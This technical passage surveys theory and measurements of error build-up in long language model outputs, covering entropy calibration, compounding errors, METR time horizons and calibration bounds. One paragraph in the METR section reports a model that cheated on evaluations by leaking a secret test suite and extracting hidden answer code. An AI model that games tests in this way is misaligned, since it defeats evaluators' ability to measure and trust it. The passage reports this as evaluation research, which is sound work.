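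These results narrow the case for DAgger. For models that share parameters across steps, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on log-loss training in every problem, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help a great deal in some problems. In one of their constructions, the demonstrator's first move follows a complicated random pattern, and the second move corrects for the first. A learner that can query the demonstrator needs to learn only the correction, not the complicated pattern it would otherwise have to learn.

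### What happened in four tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate other networks. Each imitator started from random parameters but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so an exact copy was possible in principle. They varied the length of the task and rescaled the scores so that the demonstrator's average score was the same at every length.

| Task | What the imitator had to do | Gap to the demonstrator as length grew |
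|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Make a simulated stick figure walk | About the same |
| BeamRider | Play an Atari shooting game | The same or slightly smaller |
| Car | Steer around obstacles to reach a goal | Slightly larger |
| Bracket text | Close three kinds of brackets in the right order | Larger |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, trajectories ranged from 50 to 500 steps and the demonstrators were deterministic. Longer trajectories did not hurt performance, and Foster and colleagues suspect that they helped in BeamRider because each one contained more examples.

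The bracket task is the closest to language modeling. The demonstrator was a small transformer that completed a sequence of brackets, and the imitator scored 1 for a valid completion and 0 otherwise. With the number of training sequences fixed, the gap grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the difficulty of longer sequences, which need a more complex model and so make ln M larger. In support, they found that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's parameters increased with length. This measure rose much less in the Car task, where the gap also grew less.

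This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but the measure is only a rough proxy for ln M. The same thing could happen in ordinary writing, where a long proof or report may need abilities that a paragraph doesn't. So the experiment supports the claim that length alone needn't cause errors, but it gives little reason to expect a constant error rate in long texts.

Foster and colleagues also checked whether the imitator's log loss on held-out data predicted its average score when acting by itself, during one Walker2d training run with 500 steps per trajectory. The two were closely related, as were the estimated Hellinger distance and the score. When they trained with squared error instead, some versions of the imitator had about the same held-out loss but different scores.

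### How the bounds fit together

The bound on h assumes a fixed number of trajectories as T changes, whereas T²ε and (1 − ε)^T assume a fixed error rate per step. If the distance over a whole trajectory stays the same as T grows, the error per token must shrink roughly as 1/T. With an error rate of c/T, LeCun's formula becomes (1 − c/T)^T, which approaches exp(−c) and no longer falls with length. Ross and Bagnell's bound becomes cT, or c per step.

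The error per token can shrink this way because longer sequences provide more training data. Suppose a model learns the bias of a coin from n sequences of T tosses. It trains on nT tosses, so its expected excess loss is about 1/(2nT) nats per toss, or 1/(2n) per sequence. The table compares this with the case where the total number of tosses is fixed, so making the sequences longer leaves fewer sequences.

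| Length T | Excess per toss, 100 sequences | K, 100 sequences | Excess per toss, 100,000 tosses in all | K, 100,000 tosses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |

Language model developers are usually closer to the fixed-budget case, because they have a limited number of tokens and dividing them into longer documents leaves fewer documents. With nT fixed, the bound 2 ln(M/δ)/n grows in proportion to T.

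The theorem also compares separate training runs. Asking a trained model for longer outputs doesn't reduce its excess per token. If that excess stays at 0.001 nats, the total excess K is 1 nat at 1,000 tokens and 10 nats at 10,000, and the guaranteed share of correct outputs falls from 37% to one in 22,000.

Imperfect training has a similar effect. If the optimizer stops before reaching the lowest possible log loss, Foster and colleagues' bound for a deterministic demonstrator grows in proportion to the excess loss, with no extra factor of the output length T. But they sum this excess over the whole trajectory, so a fixed excess per token still adds up with length.

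### When no candidate matches the data

Realizability is a strong assumption for text from the internet, because perhaps no model of limited size can reproduce it exactly. The assumption also fails when the demonstrator uses information that the learner can't see, or when a developer trains a small model to imitate a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in such cases minimizing log loss can select a model that is much further from P than the best candidate. If the best candidate is at squared Hellinger distance h from P, the selected model's distance can be on the order of hT.

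For example, suppose we are choosing between two models, 1% of the training documents have an unusual format, and all documents are 1,000 tokens long. A narrow model matches P on the other 99%, but gives each token of the unusual documents only a tenth of its true probability. A blurry model has an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 nats on every token of every document.

| Candidate | K, nats | Squared Hellinger distance |
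|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 23 | 0.02 |
| Blurry | 20 | 1.99 |

The blurry model has the lower log loss, although its squared Hellinger distance is about 100 times larger than the narrow model's and close to the maximum of 2. It would be only 5 times larger for documents of 10 tokens, and 39 times larger for documents of 100. The narrow model's squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 0.02, however long the documents are, because only 1% of them are unusual and a trajectory that a model completely misses counts only once, regardless of its length. In log loss, every token of such a trajectory adds 2.3 nats.

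## What long outputs of real models show

In theory, errors can build up over a long output but don't have to, so researchers have measured whether they do. For plain samples from a base model, they compare the model's uncertainty on its own text with its loss on real text. For longer tasks, they count how many steps a model completes before it fails, usually with models trained further after pretraining.

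### Entropy calibration

Log loss scores a model on real text. The same score on text the model generated gives the model's entropy. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal. If Q = P, they are equal at every position in the text.

A gap between entropy and loss that grows along the output is a sign of drift. When the model generates its first token, the prefix is a real prompt, and entropy and loss are usually close. By the 500th token, the loss still comes from real prefixes, but the entropy comes from prefixes the model wrote. If the entropy has risen and the loss hasn't, the model's own text has led to contexts where its predictions are more uncertain than on real text.

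*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives examples of passages that Qwen2.5-14B generated at different levels of entropy. Passages below 1 nat per token were either repetitive, such as a long list of tropical storms, or copied from the training data. Those at about 2.5 nats mostly read like ordinary encyclopedia text. At 5 nats and above, the passages were incoherent, and one was just a string of symbols and code fragments.

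Generated text can be bad even when its entropy equals the model's loss. A model that predicts every token by its overall frequency meets this condition and never drifts, but its output is incoherent.

### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2019. They gave each model a piece of real text to continue and measured the model's entropy at the 700th word over more than 500 outputs. The table gives the results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that seem plausible at each point.

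| Model | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own text | Rise, nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, small newspaper corpus | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, large news corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, large news corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest model, had the lowest perplexity on real text and the largest rise. The rows are only loosely comparable because they use different texts. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training or validation data, so Braverman and colleagues used New York Times articles as the real text for GPT-2.

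They also proved how large the mismatch can be for a given excess loss. The proof applies Pinsker's bound to a particular score, the negative logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the model. This score can be infinite, so they first mix a small share e of uniformly random sequences into the model. For an excess of e nats per token, T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the average entropy and the loss then differ by at most

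√(2e(T + 1)) × (ln V + ln(1/e)/T) nats per token.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and an output of 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.00001 nats per token gives a limit of 1.6 nats. This is more than the best-fitting estimate of the entropy of web text, 1.49 nats. With an excess of 0.001, the limit is above 11.5 nats, the highest entropy any prediction over that vocabulary can have, so the bound gives no information.

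Such a large mismatch can occur with the model that has a 1/T chance at each step of switching permanently to random words. If real text has an entropy of 1.5 nats per token, this model's loss at 1,000 tokens is about 1.501. On average, about 37% of its output comes after the switch, so the output's entropy is about 5.2 nats per token.

### A temperature for whole trajectories

Braverman and colleagues proved that adjusting a single number can remove the mismatch. Their method raises the probability of each whole trajectory to a power β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the β that gives the lowest loss on real text, the adjusted model's entropy equals its loss.

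The proof relies on the slope of the loss being zero at the best β. This slope is the average of ln Q over the adjusted model's samples minus its average over real text, so the two averages must be equal. The logarithm of the adjusted probability is β ln Q minus a constant, so its average is also the same on both kinds of text. The negatives of these averages are the adjusted model's entropy and loss, which are therefore equal. The adjustment can't raise the loss, because β can be set to 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

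This differs from the usual temperature setting, which adjusts each next-token prediction separately. Suppose a model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A has only one continuation, while B has 100 equally likely ones. Setting β = 2 for single tokens leaves A and B at 50% each. For whole trajectories, the one starting with A gets a weight of 0.5², or 0.25. The 100 trajectories starting with B each get 0.005², for a total of 0.0025, so the probability of B falls to about 1%. Adjusting whole trajectories therefore lowers the probability of tokens that lead to uncertain continuations, including tokens that derail the text.

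Computing the adjusted probabilities directly requires summing over every possible trajectory. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ trajectories. Braverman and colleagues call their algorithm inefficient but don't prove that a faster one is impossible.

They also tried a method that needs less computation and looks one token ahead. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the model would be about the token after it. For a recurrent network, this lowered the perplexity of long outputs by almost 20 points. This method's guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the first token after a real prefix and the prediction that follows.

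### Drift in larger models

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an internet forum and solutions to programming problems. Each continuation followed 128 tokens of human text, and the stories and programs also came with their original prompts. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and outputs could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

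The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning to the end of a passage, but entropy kept rising on text they generated. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models for programs.

To measure the effect of model size, Cao and colleagues fitted the calibration error (the average gap between entropy and loss) as a power of the number of parameters. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster as models grow.

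| Text | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Halving the error takes about 200 times as many parameters at an exponent of −0.13 and about seven times as many at −0.35. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so for prose a lower loss did little to reduce drift. The newer families did better than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to changes in the training data, especially a late stage with better and less varied text.

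The full models generated the text, but copies compressed to 4 bits per parameter computed its probabilities. This can inflate the measured entropy slightly, but it doesn't obviously explain why entropy grows over the course of the output.

### Rare tokens as a cause

The predicted exponents come from a simple theory of derailment. A model trains on m tokens, drawn independently, and then generates tokens at the rates it saw them. If it generates a token that occurred only once in training, it derails permanently, and its entropy is higher by a constant C from then on. If q is the chance of derailing at each step, the average entropy at step t is higher than at the start by

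C(1 − (1 − q)^t), which is about Cqt while qt is small.

If q is one in 2,000 and C is 5 nats, entropy is about 2 nats higher at token 1,000.

The chance q equals the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur only once. More data makes some of these rare tokens familiar but also adds new ones. In many kinds of text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^a, where rank is the word's place in a list ordered from most to least common. When the vocabulary is unlimited, q then shrinks as m^(1/a − 1). For programs, a is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data makes q ten times smaller. If a is 1.1, the same reduction takes about 10¹¹ times more data.

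The theory correctly predicts that drift falls faster with model size for programs than for prose. The evidence is thin, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only three datasets. For Wikipedia, a is 0.918, but the formula requires a to be above 1, since otherwise the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary sum to infinity. The predicted exponent of 0.089 would mean that larger models drift more, which the measurements don't show. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, while the fits use the number of parameters, on the assumption that the two grow together. They don't in the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same data.

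### What temperature and truncation change

In practice, developers suppress unlikely tokens when they generate text. They lower the temperature, or they truncate the prediction by removing some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. The table shows the effect on a prediction with four possible tokens.

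| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |

Each method replaces Q with a different distribution, Q′. The bounds in terms of K apply to Q′ only if K is the divergence of Q′ from the data, which can be far larger than that of Q. Suppose a model equals P exactly, and truncation removes 3% of the probability at each step. Then only about 6 in 10¹⁴ real texts of 1,000 tokens contain no removed token. The others have probability zero under Q′, so K is infinite and the total variation distance is almost 1.

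A weaker limit still holds for top-p sampling. The tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least p, so rescaling multiplies each token's probability by at most 1/p. The probability of any event in an output of T tokens therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/p^T. With p = 0.95, the limit allows an event to become about twice as likely over 14 tokens and about 10²² times as likely over 1,000.

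Truncation can greatly improve a bad model's output. Suppose the junk in the 99% junk model is uniformly random tokens, and P always has 20 equally likely next tokens. At the first step, the mixture gives each of these 20 tokens about 50 times the probability of any other token. Top-k sampling with k = 20 therefore keeps exactly these 20, and the output contains no junk.

Sharpening can also produce outputs that almost never occur in the data. Plain sampling from a model of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time generates realistic sequences. Always taking the more probable side generates heads on every flip, and 1,000 heads in a row has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰ under Q.

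Cao and colleagues measured entropy and loss at temperatures from 0.8 to 1. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. The temperature that made entropy and loss equal was similar for models of all sizes, as expected if large models drift about as much as small ones.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, had a similar effect. It usually lowered entropy and raised the loss, and left the largest models with too little entropy. This helps explain how chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Llama 3 was the exception, because instruction tuning increased its calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings.

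Two of the 2026 methods described earlier are relevant to decoding, the step that turns predictions into text. Price and colleagues' estimator of total variation distance could measure how far truncation moves Q′ from Q. The extra output layers in *Breaking Entropy Bounds* speed up decoding, but under the standard acceptance rule the final text has exactly the distribution Q, so bounds on Q still apply.

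### Lower entropy without higher loss

Cao and colleagues prove that, in theory, a model can become calibrated without a higher loss. Their method approximates the global adjustment by estimating each candidate token's future entropy, which is the model's total uncertainty about everything that would follow that token. If Q is the token's original probability and F its future entropy, the new probability is proportional to

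Q^(1 + α) × exp(−αF).

In the example with A and B, F is 0 for A and ln 100 for B. With α = 1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.0025, the same as under the global adjustment.

The algorithm works backward from the last position. At each position it chooses the α that minimizes the loss on real text, then trains predictors of future entropy for the preceding position. If each predictor's average error is at most δ, and each α is close enough to its optimum, the remaining mismatch is little more than 2δ per token. The loss is no higher than the original model's.

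The method needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 100 million predictors, each trained on repeated samples from the model. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that the trade-off between stable text and low loss isn't inevitable.

### Errors that lead to more errors

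Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, which is different from how often it makes mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) counted mistakes on a simple task that has one right answer at every step and requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to add its number to a running total.

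The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B did best, but it still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake, so accuracy must have fallen along the way.

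Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Larger size therefore solved the problem of long contexts, but every one of these models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

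Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training to predict the most likely continuation. If so, reducing the excess loss may not help. A record with many arithmetic errors probably comes from a careless writer, so P itself may give a high probability to another error. A model with K = 0 would give that error the same probability.

They estimate that similar failures occur in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs and looked for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. These made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Judging such cases is subjective, and the sample contains no runs where an agent made a mistake and recovered.

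### Recovery from errors

The Qwen3 models behaved differently in a mode, trained with reinforcement learning, that let them reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern of errors. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently.

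Other remedies worked less well:

- Written reasoning in models without this special training didn't solve the problem. Accuracy still fell as the number of earlier errors rose.
- Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room in the context. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
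- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, since it then saw fewer of its earlier mistakes. This works for a running total but not for tasks that depend on older information.

Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi-K2 could do more than six without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so reducing errors from 1% to 0.1% would let it complete ten times as many.

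### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on much longer tasks, mainly in software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. They attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

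The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These results rule out the prediction that generating text token by token must fail on long tasks. But they neither confirm nor refute a bound for plain samples from a base model. The agents are post-trained, so their distribution is no longer the Q that pretraining produced, and a small K for the base model need not hold for them. The agents can also run their code, read the error messages and try again.

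Checking and retrying steps can greatly raise the success rate on a long task, even though the model's distribution for a single attempt stays the same. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time. Without checks, only about one run in 38,000 gets every step right. If a test catches every failure and the agent has three independent attempts at each step, a step fails only once in 1,000 times, and about 90% of runs succeed.

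Failure doesn't rise uniformly with task length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the error rate per minute of human work were constant, a model that completed 90% of three-minute tasks would complete only 35% of 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Longer tasks may also require different skills, so these results don't measure error build-up alone.

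The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

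Performance also depends on the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

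Even a checkable task can give a misleading result, because an agent can exploit the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

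## Which calibration properties follow from low loss

Pretraining loss is tied more directly to the quality of a model's probabilities than to the length of the tasks it can complete, because log loss is a score for probabilities, while task length also depends on tools and later training. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. Entropy calibration, by contrast, compares only two averages over whole outputs. Some calibration guarantees require a small excess loss, but others require only local optimality, so they can hold for models whose excess loss is far too large for the bounds on sampled text.

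### Calibration and calibration error

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability q, it rains on a fraction q of the days with that forecast. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between q and the actual frequency, averaged over all days. If the forecast is 60% on half the days and 20% on the other half, and it rains on 50% of the first group and 25% of the second, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

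People can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a rainy day brings a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry an umbrella whenever it was at least 10%, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to the forecast.

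The ECE is flawed because it can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Suppose it rains on half of the days. A forecast of 50% every day has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster switches to 50.1% on the wet days and 49.9% on the dry ones, the ECE jumps to 0.499, even though the forecasts are slightly better. Grouping similar forecasts into bins doesn't reliably help, because the result for this forecaster depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

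The smooth calibration error avoids the jump. Each day's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The smooth calibration error multiplies each of these errors by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the forecast, then takes the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. This would equal the ECE if there were no other restriction, but the weights for any two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts do. Forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% therefore have nearly the same weight, so the weighted errors almost cancel and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005.

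### Four kinds of probability

A language model offers several probabilities that could be calibrated:

| Object | Source of the probability | Outcome to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The model's prediction at one position | The token that came next in the text |
| Multiple-choice letter | The prediction for A, B, C or D after a question | The letter of the correct answer |
| Meaning of a sampled answer | The share of many samples that have the same meaning | Whether that answer is correct |
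| Confidence in words | A phrase such as "I'm 90% sure" in the output | Whether the claim is true |

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains the third with a question about the capital of France. A model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these answers have probabilities of 30%, 25% and 15%, their shared meaning has a probability of 70%, although no single wording exceeds 30%.

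The probabilities a model states can disagree with its token probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model told in its prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure correctly. But when the model has to simulate the coin, its token probabilities for heads and tails don't match the figure.

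Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that occur in the data. It therefore acts directly on next-token probabilities, and on the probabilities of multiple-choice letters to the extent that the data contains such questions with their answers. It has no separate term for meaning or truth, so it affects the probabilities of meanings only indirectly. If a document contains the answer "It's Paris", a model can lower its loss there by moving probability from "Paris" to "It's Paris", which leaves the probability of the meaning unchanged. A small excess on the wording still guarantees a small excess on the meaning, by the same reasoning as the event inequality.

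A language model predicts statements of confidence as it does any other text. Suppose people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right 70% of the time. A model with K = 0 would write the phrase in the same circumstances, and its claims would also be right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence would be as inflated as theirs, even though its next-token probabilities would be perfectly calibrated.

### Two parts of the excess loss

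Take a yes/no question that the model answers with one token. In each context, let q be the model's probability of "yes" and p the true probability. Let f be the actual frequency of "yes" among all contexts where the model gives the same q. The excess loss in one context is kl(p, q), which can be rewritten as

kl(p, q) = kl(p, f) + p ln(f/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)).

Now average over the contexts that share the same q. The average of p is f, so the last two terms become kl(f, q). Averaging over all contexts then gives

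excess loss = average of kl(f, q) + average of kl(p, f).

The first part is the calibration error measured in nats. The second is the information in the context that the prediction doesn't use. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the same split for any finite number of outcomes and every proper loss, which is a loss whose average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Calibeating* (2022) traces the squared-error version to papers from 1963 and 1972.

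A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uses no information. Suppose half of all days have low air pressure and a 90% chance of rain, while the other half have high pressure and a 10% chance. The entropy is 0.325 nats per day. Four forecasters who work under these conditions have the following losses:

| Forecast on low- and high-pressure days | Calibration part, nats | Unused information, nats | Total loss, nats |
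|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.144 | 0 | 0.470 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Always 70% | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.780 |

The overconfident forecaster in the second row has a much lower loss than the perfectly calibrated one in the third, so ranking models by loss doesn't rank them by calibration.

Since recalibration can remove only the calibration part, *V-ECE* (2026) estimates that part by the amount that the best available recalibration lowers the loss.

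Pooling predictions can leave less information unused while making calibration worse. For example, two calibrated forecasters might each have an independent clue that is right 90% of the time about an event with even odds. The average of their forecasts has a lower loss than either forecast alone. But when both forecasts are 90%, the event happens 99% of the time, so the average is underconfident.

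### The square-root bound

Unused information is never negative, so the calibration part can't exceed the whole excess. Let e be the average excess on the yes/no question. Pinsker's bound gives kl(f, q) ≥ 2(f − q)², so the average of (f − q)² is at most e/2. An average gap is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap, and therefore

ECE ≤ √(e/2).

An excess of 0.01 nats thus allows an ECE of up to 7 percentage points. A model that gives 50% on questions whose answer is "yes" 57% of the time comes close to this limit, with an excess of 0.0098 nats. The same 7-point error adds more excess loss when the model is nearly certain. If it gives 99% on questions whose answer is "yes" 92% of the time, the excess is 0.099 nats, about ten times as large.

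Gopalan and Hu's survey offers another way to interpret the bound. They compare real outcomes with simulated ones, each drawn at random with the model's predicted probability. They show that the ECE is exactly the total variation distance between the distribution of predictions paired with real outcomes and the distribution of the same predictions paired with simulated outcomes. A model is well calibrated if an observer who sees only its predictions can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

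The e in this bound is the excess loss on the questions themselves, which can be as high as K/r when the average excess over all tokens is K and the answers make up a fraction r of those tokens. If yes/no answers are one token in 1,000, the average excess would have to be at most 0.00001 nats to guarantee an ECE below 7 points. That is thousands of times smaller than the best-fitting estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

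### Calibration through local optimality

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a better guarantee, one that depends only on the calibration part and not on the unused information. It starts with perfect calibration, where every forecast equals the observed frequency. This holds exactly when no relabeling of the predictions lowers the loss. For example, if it rains on 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 60% lowers the loss.

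A network can't necessarily represent every relabeling, so their main theorem considers only smooth ones. For log loss, these adjust the logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), which is the number a network computes just before it converts its result to a probability. The adjustment can add between −4 and 4 to the logit. The amount depends only on the logit and can't change faster than the logit does. Let g be the most that any such adjustment lowers the average loss, and c the smooth calibration error, with weights that vary smoothly with the logit. (The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than c.) Then

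2c² ≤ g ≤ 4c.

The left half gives c ≤ √(g/2), which has the same form as the square-root bound with g in place of e. The right half implies that if a model is nearly calibrated, smooth adjustments can gain little. The entropy appears in neither half. The forecaster who always says 50% has an excess of 0.368 nats, but both g and c are zero.

Suppose a model gives 70% to its answers on a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696 nats. Subtracting 0.44 from the logit changes 70% to 60% and lowers the loss to 0.673. Here c is at least 0.1, so by the theorem some adjustment must lower the loss by at least 0.02 nats, and this one lowers it by 0.023. If such questions make up only a tenth of the total, the loss averaged over all questions falls by at most 0.0023 nats. The reduction may be smaller because a smooth adjustment can't change only the predictions at 70%.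 The shift has to shrink gradually on either side of 70%, so it also changes predictions between about 60% and 78%, which may already have been well calibrated.

For real models, e is much larger than g. For Qwen2.5-72B, e was at least 0.29 nats per token on Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' texts. At that value, the square-root bound allows an error of 38 percentage points on a yes/no question about the next token, such as whether it is a comma. But the corrections they fitted lowered the loss by at most about 0.006 nats. If no smooth adjustment could do better, the smooth calibration error on such a question would be at most 6 points. That error is an average over all the tokens in those texts, so a model could be badly calibrated on a rare kind of question even if no adjustment would lower the overall loss much. A guarantee for that kind of question requires local optimality on it specifically.

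### Whether training reaches local optimality

The theorem doesn't establish that training makes g small. Logistic regression also minimizes log loss, and it can fail to make g small. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the answer is always "no" for inputs between −3 and −1, "yes" or "no" with equal probability between −1 and 1, and always "yes" between 1 and 3. Logistic regression has to fit a fixed S-shaped curve to these three levels. Where the best curve predicts a 75% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" only half of the time. Changing the curve's shape would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't do that.

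A deep network is more flexible, and a few extra layers could compute a smooth adjustment, which is a simple function of one number. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such an adjustment could easily lower the loss, either training would already have found it or the developers would have added a layer and trained again. They also prove a formal version for squared error. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest sum of loss and a complexity penalty, and that any adjustment increases the penalty by at most λ. Then no adjustment can lower the loss by more than λ, since the adjusted model would otherwise have a lower sum. It is a conjecture that ordinary training behaves like this.

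The argument requires local optimality on new data. Some earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fit the training images almost perfectly, and they were poorly calibrated on new images. Large language models are trained on much of their data only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text from the same source.

### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence to whole answers. A rule sorts the answers into classes, for example by meaning, and the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. They prove that, for every model and every sorting rule, this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on it lowers the loss over whole answers.

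But a language model has to make such an adjustment one token at a time. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to answers that mean Paris, and that it is right on only 60% of questions where its confidence is 70%. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer that means Paris by 6/7 and of every other answer by 4/3. If 90% of the answers beginning with "It" mean Paris, the model must multiply the probability of "It" as the first token by 0.9 × 6/7 + 0.1 × 4/3, or about 0.905. To compute this factor, the model needs both the 70% and the 90% before it has written an answer.

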